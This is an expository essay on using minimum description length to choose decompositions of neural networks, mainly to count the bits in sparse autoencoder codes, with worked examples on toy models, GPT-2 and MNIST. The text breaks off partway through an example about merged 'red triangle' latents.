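# Minimum description length as a criterion for decomposing neural networks into features and mechanisms

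## What is a description length, and why apply it to a neural network?

Minimum description length (MDL) is a statistical principle for choosing between models of data. We add the bits needed to state the model to the bits needed to state the data with the model's help, and choose the model with the smallest total. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have recently used MDL to choose how to divide a network into parts. A trained network doesn't come with labelled parts, and many different decompositions add up to the same network. These researchers propose choosing the decomposition that lets us describe what the network does on each input in the fewest bits, at a fixed accuracy.

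### A small network and its parts

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The layer usually also applies a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and a neuron is one entry of that vector.

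Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied about the smallest network in which neurons turn out to be the wrong parts to look at. Its input $x$ has five numbers, each standing for one property of some imagined data. They call such a property a feature, and the word has come to cover the direction in activation space that stands for the property. The network squeezes the five numbers into two and then tries to recover all five:

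$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the weight matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the two-dimensional hidden layer $h$. A plane can hold at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and if the features are always active, the trained network keeps the two most important features and drops the rest. But if each feature is active on only 5% of inputs, training produces five directions spaced 72 degrees apart, forming a regular pentagon.

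An idealised pentagon shows how five numbers can pass through two. Suppose every column has a length of about 1.20 and every entry of $b$ is −0.45. When feature 1 alone is on, at strength 1, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The two neighbouring outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the two farther ones are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the output matches the input. When features 1 and 3 are on together, both of their outputs fall to zero and the output for feature 2, which lies between them, rises to 0.45. The output then omits both features that were present and includes one that was absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If five independent features are each on for 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs, so these errors are rare.

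Superposition is their name for this storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. It leaves the individual hidden units without a meaning of their own: the first one takes the values 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37 for the five features in turn. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives examples from real vision models, where single neurons fire on unrelated things such as poetry and dice. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to serve several features. (The converse fails. Two features that lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer make both neurons respond to both features, with no superposition at all.)

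Features describe what an activation represents. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that the network can use on some inputs and not on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) identifies the columns of $W$ as the mechanisms of this same small network. Setting every column of $W$ except column $c$ to zero leaves a matrix that gives almost the same output as $W$ when only feature $c$ is active, and contributes nothing when feature $c$ is off. The five matrices made this way sum to $W$, and each has rank one, meaning that it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find these five matrices, because singular value decomposition splits a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces.

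In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) deliberately define "mechanism" only loosely. They assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, or at least uses some much more than others. This assumption is reasonable, but without it there would be no separable parts to look for.

Neurons, attention heads and layers are the parts an engineer would name first, but they match a network's mechanisms less well than one might hope. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to approximate 100 different functions, and it did better than a network that gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the rest, so its neurons cannot correspond one-to-one to functions. In a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found single attention behaviours spread over several attention heads (the units that move information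 between positions in a text). Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that one can often rewrite a computation to use fewer or more layers, which makes depth a choice of implementation.

Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate. They object that it is longer than it needs to be and that its pieces mix unrelated functions. The first objection is about length, which we can measure.

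### Counting bits

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every message a sender might send. The description length of a message is the number of bits in its string, given a receiver who already knows the code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of three symbols with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split a stream of bits into symbols without separators.

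Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may start with 0, and half of all possible strings are gone. In general the lengths $L$ of such a code must satisfy $\sum 2^{-L} \le 1$. Probabilities also have to sum to one, so one can treat each length as a probability in disguise:

$$L = -\log_2 p$$

An event of probability 1/2 costs one bit, an event of probability 1/4 costs two, and a one-in-a-thousand event costs about ten. (Lengths between whole numbers are harmless. A sender who encodes a long message as one block loses at most one bit to rounding on the whole of it.)

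If events occur with probabilities $p$, these lengths give the shortest possible average message. That average is the entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. For a feature of the pentagon network that is active 5% of the time, stating that it is on takes 4.32 bits and stating that it is off takes 0.07, for an average of 0.29 bits. Stating which of the five features are on therefore takes about 1.4 bits per input, compared with five bits for a plain yes or no for each. Compression and sparse activity are related mainly because a rare event takes few bits on average, even though it takes many when it happens.

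The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise the sender could assign the string "1" to whatever turned up. Grünwald shows that when the code is fixed in advance, at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all strings of a given length can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a series of fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million, so a large saving is good evidence that the data contain a regularity.

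How should one count the cost of the regularity itself? The simplest answer is the two-part code, in which the sender first states a hypothesis $H$ and then states the data $D$ with its help, for a total of

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Grünwald's example is fitting a polynomial to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which the sender must also transmit. A polynomial through every point leaves no errors but has as many coefficients as there are points. The total number of bits is usually smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

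The second term has a natural code, with length $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, but the first term, the length of the hypothesis, does not. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which Grünwald treats as the weak spot of the two-part method. In many standard problems, almost any fixed code will lead to the right hypothesis given enough data, but that is little help with a small sample. Later versions of MDL avoid the problem for well-behaved statistical models by never encoding the hypothesis separately. The problem remains for anyone who assigns a length in bits to a dictionary of features or a piece of a network.

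Activations and weights are real numbers, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The sender therefore rounds each value to $B$ bits, and each halving of the rounding step adds one bit per value. Rounding loses information, so a description length is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Otherwise, the shortest message would be to send nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore fix a tolerance first and look for the shortest description within it. The tolerance can limit either the error in the reconstructed activation or the change in the network's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original.

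### A dense list against a sparse one

Suppose a receiver needs the values of $D$ items, of which only $L_0$ are nonzero. (The symbol $L_0$ is the usual one for a count of nonzero entries.) The dense way is to send all $D$ values in order, at a cost of $D \times B$ bits. The sparse way is to send only the nonzero values, each with its address. An address among $D$ items takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so the sparse list costs

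$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The two are equal when

$$L_0 = \frac{D\,B}{B + \log_2 D}$$

With 1,024 items and 8 bits per value, the dense list takes 8,192 bits. Each entry in the sparse list takes 18 bits, 10 for the address and 8 for the value, so the sparse list takes fewer bits in total when at most 455 items, about 44%, are active. With 65,536 items at the same precision, an address takes 16 bits and the threshold falls to a third of the items. Higher precision raises the threshold because the address then makes up less of each entry.

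But the figure of 455 applies only to this pair of codes. A sender could instead use a bitmap, which transmits one bit per item to mark whether it is active, followed by the active values. This takes $D + L_0 B$ bits.

| Active items out of 1,024 | Dense list (bits) | Sparse list (bits) | Bitmap plus values (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,192 | 180 | 1,104 |
| 100 | 8,192 | 1,800 | 1,824 |
| 455 | 8,192 | 8,190 | 4,664 |
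| 896 | 8,192 | 16,128 | 8,192 |

The dense list is longer than the bitmap until 896 items are active, when the two are equal. The sparse list could also be shortened. It sends addresses in a particular order although the order carries no information, which wastes about 22 of the 180 bits in the first row, and it ignores the fact that some items are active more often than others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore present the sparse formula as an upper bound, and use entropy where they know how often each item takes each value. Any sensible sparse code is much shorter than the dense list when very few items are active, but in the middle of the range, whether it is shorter depends on the code.

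### From Rissanen to sparse dictionaries

The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute that length for every string. Jorma Rissanen's MDL principle, which he began to publish in 1978, is less general but uses codes whose lengths we can calculate. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, ten years earlier.

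Hinton and van Camp brought the principle to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a receiver who can see the inputs of a training set but not the correct outputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then, for each training case, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. If both parties code the weights with a fixed bell curve centered on zero, the description length of the weights is proportional to the sum of their squares, and the total message length is the usual training objective with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

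Hinton and van Camp thought this wasted bits, because it states every weight to the same fine precision even where a rough value would do. They instead trained a mean and a variance for each weight. The number of bits needed to send a weight is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure in bits of how far one distribution lies from another) between the trained distribution and a distribution agreed in advance. A noisy weight takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the outputs less accurate, so the corrections take more bits. Training minimizes the total number of bits for the weights and corrections.

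In the same period, Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* focused on the hidden activations instead of the weights. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a hidden code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Hinton and Zemel divided its description length into the bits needed to describe the code, the reconstruction errors, and the weights that do the reconstructing. They ignored the bits for the weights, which are described only once, on the grounds that their share becomes negligible with enough data.

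One of their examples resembles later arguments about features. The data were small images of curves, each built from a few connected segments. A network that had to pick one of 24 hidden units for the whole image needed 4 bits for the code and 36 for the errors. A network that picked one unit from each of four groups of six needed 7 bits for the code and about 18 for the errors. Each group had learned to represent the height of one segment. Using these reusable parts lengthened the code by 3 bits but reduced the total from 40 bits to about 25. A linear method with 24 units needed slightly fewer bits for the errors but many more for the code.

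A code can be short even when many units are active. Zemel and Hinton (1993), in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, trained hidden units to form a bump of activity with a standard shape, so the sender can describe all the active units by giving the position of the bump's centre.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied the principle to sparse dictionary models. These models represent each signal, such as an image patch, as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary, plus an error. Users had to set the dictionary size, the number of vectors per signal and several other constants by hand, and mostly judged these settings by how good the final images looked. Ramírez and Sapiro instead counted the bits needed to describe the coefficients, the errors and the dictionary, and chose the dictionary size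 and sparsity that minimized the total. They also required this total to be smaller than the number of bits needed to send the raw data, so they had to treat the rounding of values rigorously. A sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers now use to find features, is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary for activations.

### What is the data, and what is the model?

Research on neural networks uses bit counts in three ways. The formulas look nearly identical, so people can easily apply a result from one use to another where it doesn't hold.

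Hinton and van Camp wanted to train a network to be compressible. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) pursued the same goal in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started from small networks that solve formal-language tasks perfectly and tested which training penalties leave the solution intact. On balanced parentheses, the MDL penalty kept a network of 113 bits. A standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights led to a network of 753 bits, with a test loss 7.5% above the optimum. They argue that having small weights or few weights doesn't guarantee simplicity, since a single weight with enough digits could hold a whole corpus. Their penalty has no usable gradient, so they had to search with a genetic algorithm.

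A different aim is to compress the training data with the network's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes a two-part version in which a sender transmits the network's parameters and then the labels of the training examples. The labels take $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to them. The sum is the same as Hinton and van Camp's, but here it measures how much regularity the network has found in the labels. The question is whether a network that compresses the labels well also does well on new examples.

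The goal here is to compress an explanation of a trained network without changing the network's weights. In Gauderis and colleagues' account, the network's behaviour becomes the data and the explanation becomes the hypothesis. An investigator can read every weight and run the network on any input, so there is no measurement noise of the sort that statisticians worry about. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum faithfulness for the explanation and then minimise its complexity, instead of adding the two terms of the two-part code together.

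These uses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose a network has memorised a million unrelated facts. Its weights hold so much information that no code will shrink them much. But each input uses only a few of the facts, and a short message can state which ones. Braun and colleagues describe this sort of case. They suppose that a network's knowledge that the sky is blue lies along one direction in weight space, perhaps spread over many neurons and layers, and that removing it would not change how the network handles inputs unrelated to the sky.

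Part of Rissanen's outlook fits this third use poorly. Grünwald stresses that MDL is a strategy for finding useful regularities and doesn't imply that simple models are more likely to be true. Rissanen himself rejected the idea that there was a true distribution behind the data to find. People who take networks apart usually want more than a useful summary. Braun and colleagues want to find the mechanisms the network itself uses. A short description alone doesn't guarantee this, so they also require the pieces to sum to the network's actual weights.

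The two papers also describe different things. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits a receiver needs to rebuild an activation, a vector the network has already computed. Braun and colleagues aim to shorten the description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input.

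## How many bits does a sparse autoencoder need to describe activations?

A receiver who already has the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild an activation from a short message listing which dictionary vectors to add and how much of each. We can count the bits in this sparse list and use the count to compare SAEs.

### Training an SAE, and the pull towards width

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the standard SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

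$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces a list $a$ of $D$ numbers, one for each dictionary entry, where $D$ is usually many times larger than $d$. A dictionary entry together with its value on a given input is called a latent. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. The decoder then multiplies each dictionary vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its value and adds up the results.

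Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping few latents active. The number of active latents, L0, has no useful gradient, so older SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' values instead (the L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each input and zero the rest. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest values across a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another. Many training recipes also add a term to revive dead latents, which never become active. In every version, the user must choose the width $D$ and set L0, either directly or through a penalty.

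Suppose we choose a dictionary by fixing the error and minimizing L0. Adding a vector leaves all the old codes available, so the lowest achievable L0 can't rise and often falls. If three latents tend to be active together in similar proportions, one new vector equal to their sum can replace them on those inputs. This can continue until the dictionary has a separate vector for every activation in the dataset. L0 is then 1 and the error is zero, but the dictionary is just a list of the data.

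Well before that extreme, wider dictionaries replace broad latents with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes and sorts the larger SAE's latents into novel latents, which the smaller SAE lacks, and reconstruction latents, which resemble ones it already has. It recommends training SAEs of several widths and seeing which suits the task, which is sensible but leaves us without a criterion for choosing the width.

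### The sender, the receiver and the tolerance

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose bits as the criterion. They imagine sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, its latent values $z$ (the list $a$ above). The total is a two-part code:

$$\mathrm{DL} = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

They define the minimal description length at tolerance $\varepsilon$ as

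$$\mathrm{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min \mathrm{DL}(\mathrm{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

and call an SAE $\varepsilon$-MDL-optimal if it attains this minimum. In practice the minimum runs only over the SAEs that someone has trained, so "optimal" means the best of that set.

Bits alone would pick the wrong winner, though. Consider GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It computes its activations from a text made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its vocabulary has 50,257 of them. A sender can therefore name the next token in at most 15.6 bits, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can compute the activation exactly. No SAE comes near that, and the message explains nothing about the activation. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which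 a learned code carried a transformer's intermediate activations in 150 bits per token, against 12,288 uncompressed, without making its predictions any worse. (Training there seems to have included a penalty on the number of bits, so those activations may be easier to compress than GPT-2's.)

Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes with a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. An explanation $e$ has this property if explaining several latents together amounts to explaining each one separately:

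$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Each latent should add to the description without changing what the others mean, as "big", "blue" and "bouncy" each add something to "ball". For activations, the contributions are combined by vector addition. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could study it if the meaning of each latent depended on which others were active. A linear decoder satisfies the condition automatically, but an arbitrary nonlinear decoder doesn't, however few bits it needs, because one can't tell what a latent contributes without knowing the others. Trees of latents are also allowed, in which a child can be active only when its parent is.

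A linear decoder guarantees only that the reconstructed vectors add. The network's later layers are nonlinear, so their response to the sum may differ from the sum of their responses to the parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves distinguish additivity in the decoder from the claim that the network's underlying features combine by addition.

If we have to be able to read each latent separately, we should also count its bits separately, so the description length is the sum of the latents' individual entropies. This sum is never smaller than the latents' joint entropy, and it is larger whenever some latents tend to occur together. We give up some compression so that we can inspect the latents one at a time.

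The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the reconstruction error or the network's prediction loss. With a small dataset, measure the reconstruction error on held-out data.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the loss would exceed the tolerance. This gives the precision $B$.
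4. For each latent, estimate how often it takes each rounded value, including zero, and compute the entropy. Add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

Step 2 takes the most compute, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because it means training a whole sweep of SAEs to keep one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise a more basic objection, that the method can't pick an L0 for a given width because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. I would say instead that the method does pick an L0, but that the choice of error tolerance $\varepsilon$ already determines it. At a given width, fewer active latents mean fewer bits but more error, so the shortest admissible description is the one with the lowest L0 that still meets $\varepsilon$.

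That choice can determine whether the latents are meaningful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true features. At an L0 of 5, the SAE blended features that tended to occur together and had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. If we had set $\varepsilon$ at 3, the blended SAE would pass with five active latents, while the true dictionary would need more. At equal precision, the blended SAE would give the shorter description, so the five steps would select it.

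Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove a related result that counts active latents (L0) instead of bits. They assume, among other simplifications, that the true features are mutually perpendicular. If the best SAE at some L0 mixes features, any SAE with unmixed latents that reconstructs at least as well must use more active latents. For example, when two features often occur together, representing both with one latent uses fewer active latents than giving each its own.

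A strict tolerance avoids the problem in the artificial data, but nobody knows how strict it has to be for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead looked for the right L0 by measuring the average similarity between dictionary vectors, which should rise when latents blend features. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this pointed to an L0 of around 200, at which the latents were also best at detecting known properties of the text. At 7 bits per value, such an SAE needs 4,400 bits per token. One with an L0 of 100 needs 2,200, so minimizing bits would select it unless the tolerance excluded it.

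### The GPT-2 calculation

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a public SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. It has about 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. They allow 7 bits per active value (8-bit rounding, minus the sign, because latents are never negative) and apply the sparse-list formula:

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) = 65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token}$$

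An activation in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so sending it directly at 7 bits per number takes 5,376 bits. Raw activations can be negative, and a sign bit would raise this to 6,144. The sparse extreme is a hypothetical dictionary with one row for every possible text of 128 tokens, the length on which Bloom trained the SAE. Only one row is ever active, and describing an activation this way is estimated to take 13,993 bits. On these figures, the SAE needs far fewer bits than either extreme.

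The last figure is miscalculated. Such a dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ rows, so an address takes $128 \times 15.6 \approx 1{,}999$ bits. The published number is 7 times 1,999, but the formula adds the 7 bits of precision to the address length. With $L_0 = 1$, the total is 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The SAE description is still shorter, but by about 600 bits instead of a factor of ten, and the giant table now needs far fewer bits than the raw activations.

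The SAE's own figure of 1,405 bits is too high because the sparse list wastes bits on the order of the addresses. The addresses take about 950 bits, and dropping the order of the 65 items saves $\log_2 65! \approx 302$ of them. The active set then takes about 650 bits and the whole message about 1,100. This saving is compatible with independent additivity, because coding a separate on-or-off flag for each latent takes about as few bits. If all 25,000 latents were active equally often, on 0.26% of tokens, the flags would take about 652 bits by entropy, and unequal frequencies would lower that further.

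A larger problem is that the SAE loses information and the other two don't. It explains 93% of the variance in the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason, but I think the unfairness is large. Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how few bits a signal needs at a given error, puts an upper limit on the bits an ideal code needs to preserve 93% of the variance:

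$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9 \text{ bits per number}$$

For 768 numbers that is about 1,470 bits, and real activations may well need fewer. So most of the apparent fourfold advantage over raw activations could come from the SAE's lower accuracy. The calculation illustrates how the terms in the formula trade off, but it doesn't establish that the SAE's code is shorter than a dense code with the same error.

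### When is the dictionary free?

All the figures so far leave out the bits for the decoder. In the forum version of their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by assuming a large dataset, as Hinton and Zemel did when they left out the weights. Mencattini and colleagues also leave out these bits, treating the SAE's weights as already shared by sender and receiver. Ramírez and Sapiro did include the bits for the dictionary.

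If the description length leaves out the dictionary, a lookup table can score far better than an SAE. Take a dataset of a billion GPT-2 activations and a dictionary with one row for each. An address takes 30 bits, so the formula gives about 37 bits per token with no error, almost 40 times fewer than for the SAE. But each row holds 768 numbers at 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits. Including the table brings the total to about 5,400 bits per token, slightly more than sending the raw activations, because the table contains all of them and the addresses are extra.

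The full cost for $N$ activations makes the condition explicit:

$$\text{bits per activation} = L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) + \frac{D\,d\,B}{N}$$

The last term is tiny for the GPT-2 SAE. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, lists the exact width as 24,576 latents, so the dictionary takes 24,576 × 768 × 7, or 132 million, bits. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the page that accompanies the released weights, training used 300 million tokens. Spread over those tokens, the dictionary adds 0.44 bits per token. Spread over 100,000 tokens, it would add about 1,300 bits per token and nearly double the description length.

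| Description of a GPT-2 activation | Dictionary left out (bits per token) | Dictionary counted (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, 7 bits per number | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| SAE, ordered addresses, 300 million tokens | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| SAE, unordered set, 300 million tokens | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |
| Table with a row per activation, 1 billion tokens | 37 | about 5,400 |

The dictionary can therefore be left out when its size stays fixed as the data grow and the term $DdB/N$ is small compared with the differences in code length between the SAEs being compared. For example, doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAE adds one bit to each address, and the wider SAE matches the original's code length if it needs only 62 active latents instead of 65. At 300 million tokens, its extra dictionary entries add less than half a bit per token, so ignoring them can hardly change the result. If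 a search lets the width grow in proportion to the data, however, the dictionary term does not shrink, and leaving it out could change which SAE has the shorter code.

Held-out data give some protection too. A table of a billion stored activations has no row for a new one, and its nearest row will usually miss a strict tolerance. The table of every possible text does cover new inputs, but there the address is so long that the formula rejects it without any help. (Someone who decomposes a network's weights can build lookup tables as well, and needs other defences.)

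The training objective can also include a term for the dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises the sum of the squared error, an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and a penalty for each dictionary vector equal to its largest coefficient in the data. This last penalty is zero for a vector that no input uses, and it doesn't grow with how often a vector is used. The paper interprets the three terms as code lengths for the errors, the coefficients and the dictionary. It uses the method to compress vision-language models, not to look for interpretable features.

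### The "bounce"

A year before the MDL-SAE paper, a group at the AI company Anthropic tried a bit count that did include the dictionary. When they wrote "Features as the Simplest Factorization", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), they had no satisfactory definition of a feature and no way of knowing how many features a dictionary-learning method should learn. They proposed solving both problems by defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations.

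They wrote the activations as $A = SD$, where $S$ holds the sparse codes and $D$ here is the dictionary itself. They sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, used the bin frequencies to calculate how many bits each entry takes, and added up the bits for both matrices. A larger dictionary takes more bits, but it may allow sparser codes that take fewer.

The test used synthetic data with known factors, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. Dictionary learning was run on this data with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The curve of error against total information "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. Solutions of that size gave the best available combinations of error and bits, and their dictionary vectors matched the true directions most closely.

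This is encouraging, and it's a stricter test than finding that some intermediate width has the smallest bit count. We should expect a minimum whether or not there are true features, because addresses get longer as a dictionary widens and L0 usually falls. But the data came from exactly the kind of sparse sum that the method assumes. The researchers left open whether real activations show a bounce, though they said one would be significant evidence for "real features". They asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

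### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues experimented on real rather than synthetic data, though not on a language model. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs reconstruct the images themselves, so the "activations" here are pixels.

They held the mean squared error on test images at 0.0150 and varied the width and L0. Rounding to about 5 bits per active value changed the error by roughly 0.0001, about as much as it already varied between SAEs. They then computed the description length of each SAE and looked at a sample of its latents, from frequently active to rarely active.

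Narrow SAEs with many active latents had long descriptions, and the length grew in proportion to L0, presumably because most of the bits encoded the active values. Their latents looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, or like the diffuse patterns from principal component analysis. Very wide SAEs with few active latents also had long descriptions, because specifying which latents were active took so many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits, close to copies of training images. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This agrees with Hinton and Zemel's result for images of curves.

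Strokes are a natural way to decompose a digit, and minimizing description length led to them without any explicit preference for strokes. But the evidence comes from one dataset at one tolerance, and the judgement that strokes are the better features rests on looking at pictures. The whole-digit latents were also noisy because the widest SAEs had begun to overfit and Ayonrinde and colleagues had to stop their training early, so some of the noise at the sparse end may come from having too few images rather than from sparsity.

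Ignoring the bits needed to describe the dictionary is also harder to justify with such a small dataset. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 5 bits per entry, each latent adds about 0.065 bits per image, so a dictionary of 1,000 latents adds 65 bits. That may be enough to move the minimum, but any shift would be towards narrower SAEs, which would strengthen the case against memorised digits.

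Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the result of their non-synthetic experiment as a bounce like Anthropic's. They also noticed that description length started to rise at about the width where dead latents began to accumulate. If this held more widely, dead latents would offer an easy way to find the right width, but they didn't test it systematically.

### Language models since 2024

Very little work has followed this up on language models, the networks interpretability researchers mostly care about. No published study seems to have carried out the five-step procedure on one, comparing a range of SAEs at matched error and choosing the one that needs the fewest total bits. Two projects come close in different ways.

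In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use entropy to measure a network rather than to choose an SAE. They take each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation across many inputs, compute the entropy $H$ of those shares in nats, and call $e^H$ the number of effective features. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600 because many of them were active only rarely or weakly. This entropy describes how activity is spread over the dictionary, whereas the entropy in the MDL-SAE count describes how many bits one activation takes.

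In their tests on small networks trained on an artificial parity task, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided the L1 penalty was 0.1 or more. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every size they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting. The entropy therefore gave a stable answer only with a suitable choice of penalty.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, added an entropy term to the training loss, which Ayonrinde and colleagues had suggested as future work. Each latent is either 0 or 1, so its entropy over a batch is easy to compute. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The loss also includes the reconstruction error and a penalty on latents that vary together, which brings the sum of the separate entropies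 closer to the joint entropy. The entropy term isn't quite a code length, because it includes the bits for a latent being on but omits those for its being off. The omission is small for latents that are rarely on, but it means that a latent that is always or almost always on adds almost nothing to the term.

A synthetic test used vectors generated from $r$ independent coin flips, so the right answer was $r$ bits. The autoencoder's estimate was close to $r$ with the entropy and covariance penalties and clearly too high without them. On Llama 3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, the estimates stayed below 700 bits per activation. Storing only the latents with surprising values reduced 16,713 megabytes of activations to between 141 and 178 megabytes at the default settings, including the autoencoder. But the cosine similarity between the restored activations and the originals was only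 0.68 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the same direction.

To measure how easy the latents were to understand, Cho and colleagues asked a language model to describe each one and then judge whether the description fitted new examples. Across five layers of two Llama models, the binary autoencoder usually produced the most latents with some valid description. In layer 11 of the smaller model, it produced 3,882, against 2,540 for a TopK SAE. But its average score was below the TopK SAE's in all five layers, for example 0.36 against 0.44 in layer 11. Cho and colleagues suggest that it picks up complex features that are hard to put into words, and they report that its average becomes the best once they remove some of the low-scoring latents. The comparison can't show whether the pressure towards fewer bits made the latents easier to understand, because the binary autoencoder's reconstruction error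 was also somewhat higher in each layer and the ordinary SAEs have no bit counts to compare with its own.

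## When do fewer bits and fewer active features disagree?

Every active latent takes bits to send, so a dictionary with a lower L0 usually gives a shorter description. But L0 counts each active latent as one, while the number of bits depends on how predictable the latent is. Ayonrinde and colleagues give two small examples where the two measures pick different dictionaries. In both, features are either on or off and every dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly, so the comparison depends only on L0 and description length.

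### A latent for "red triangle"

Suppose feature A is "red" and feature B is "triangle". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show how an SAE can merge unrelated features. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs a red triangle by adding two vectors, $v_A + v_B$. An SAE with three latents can instead have one for "red but not a triangle", one for "a triangle but not red", and one for "red triangle", whose dictionary vector is $v_A + v_B$. At most one of these latents is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the extra latent as a simple model of feature splitting.

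Let A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and let both occur on a fraction $q$. The two-latent dictionary has an L0 of 0.2. The three-latent dictionary has an L0 of

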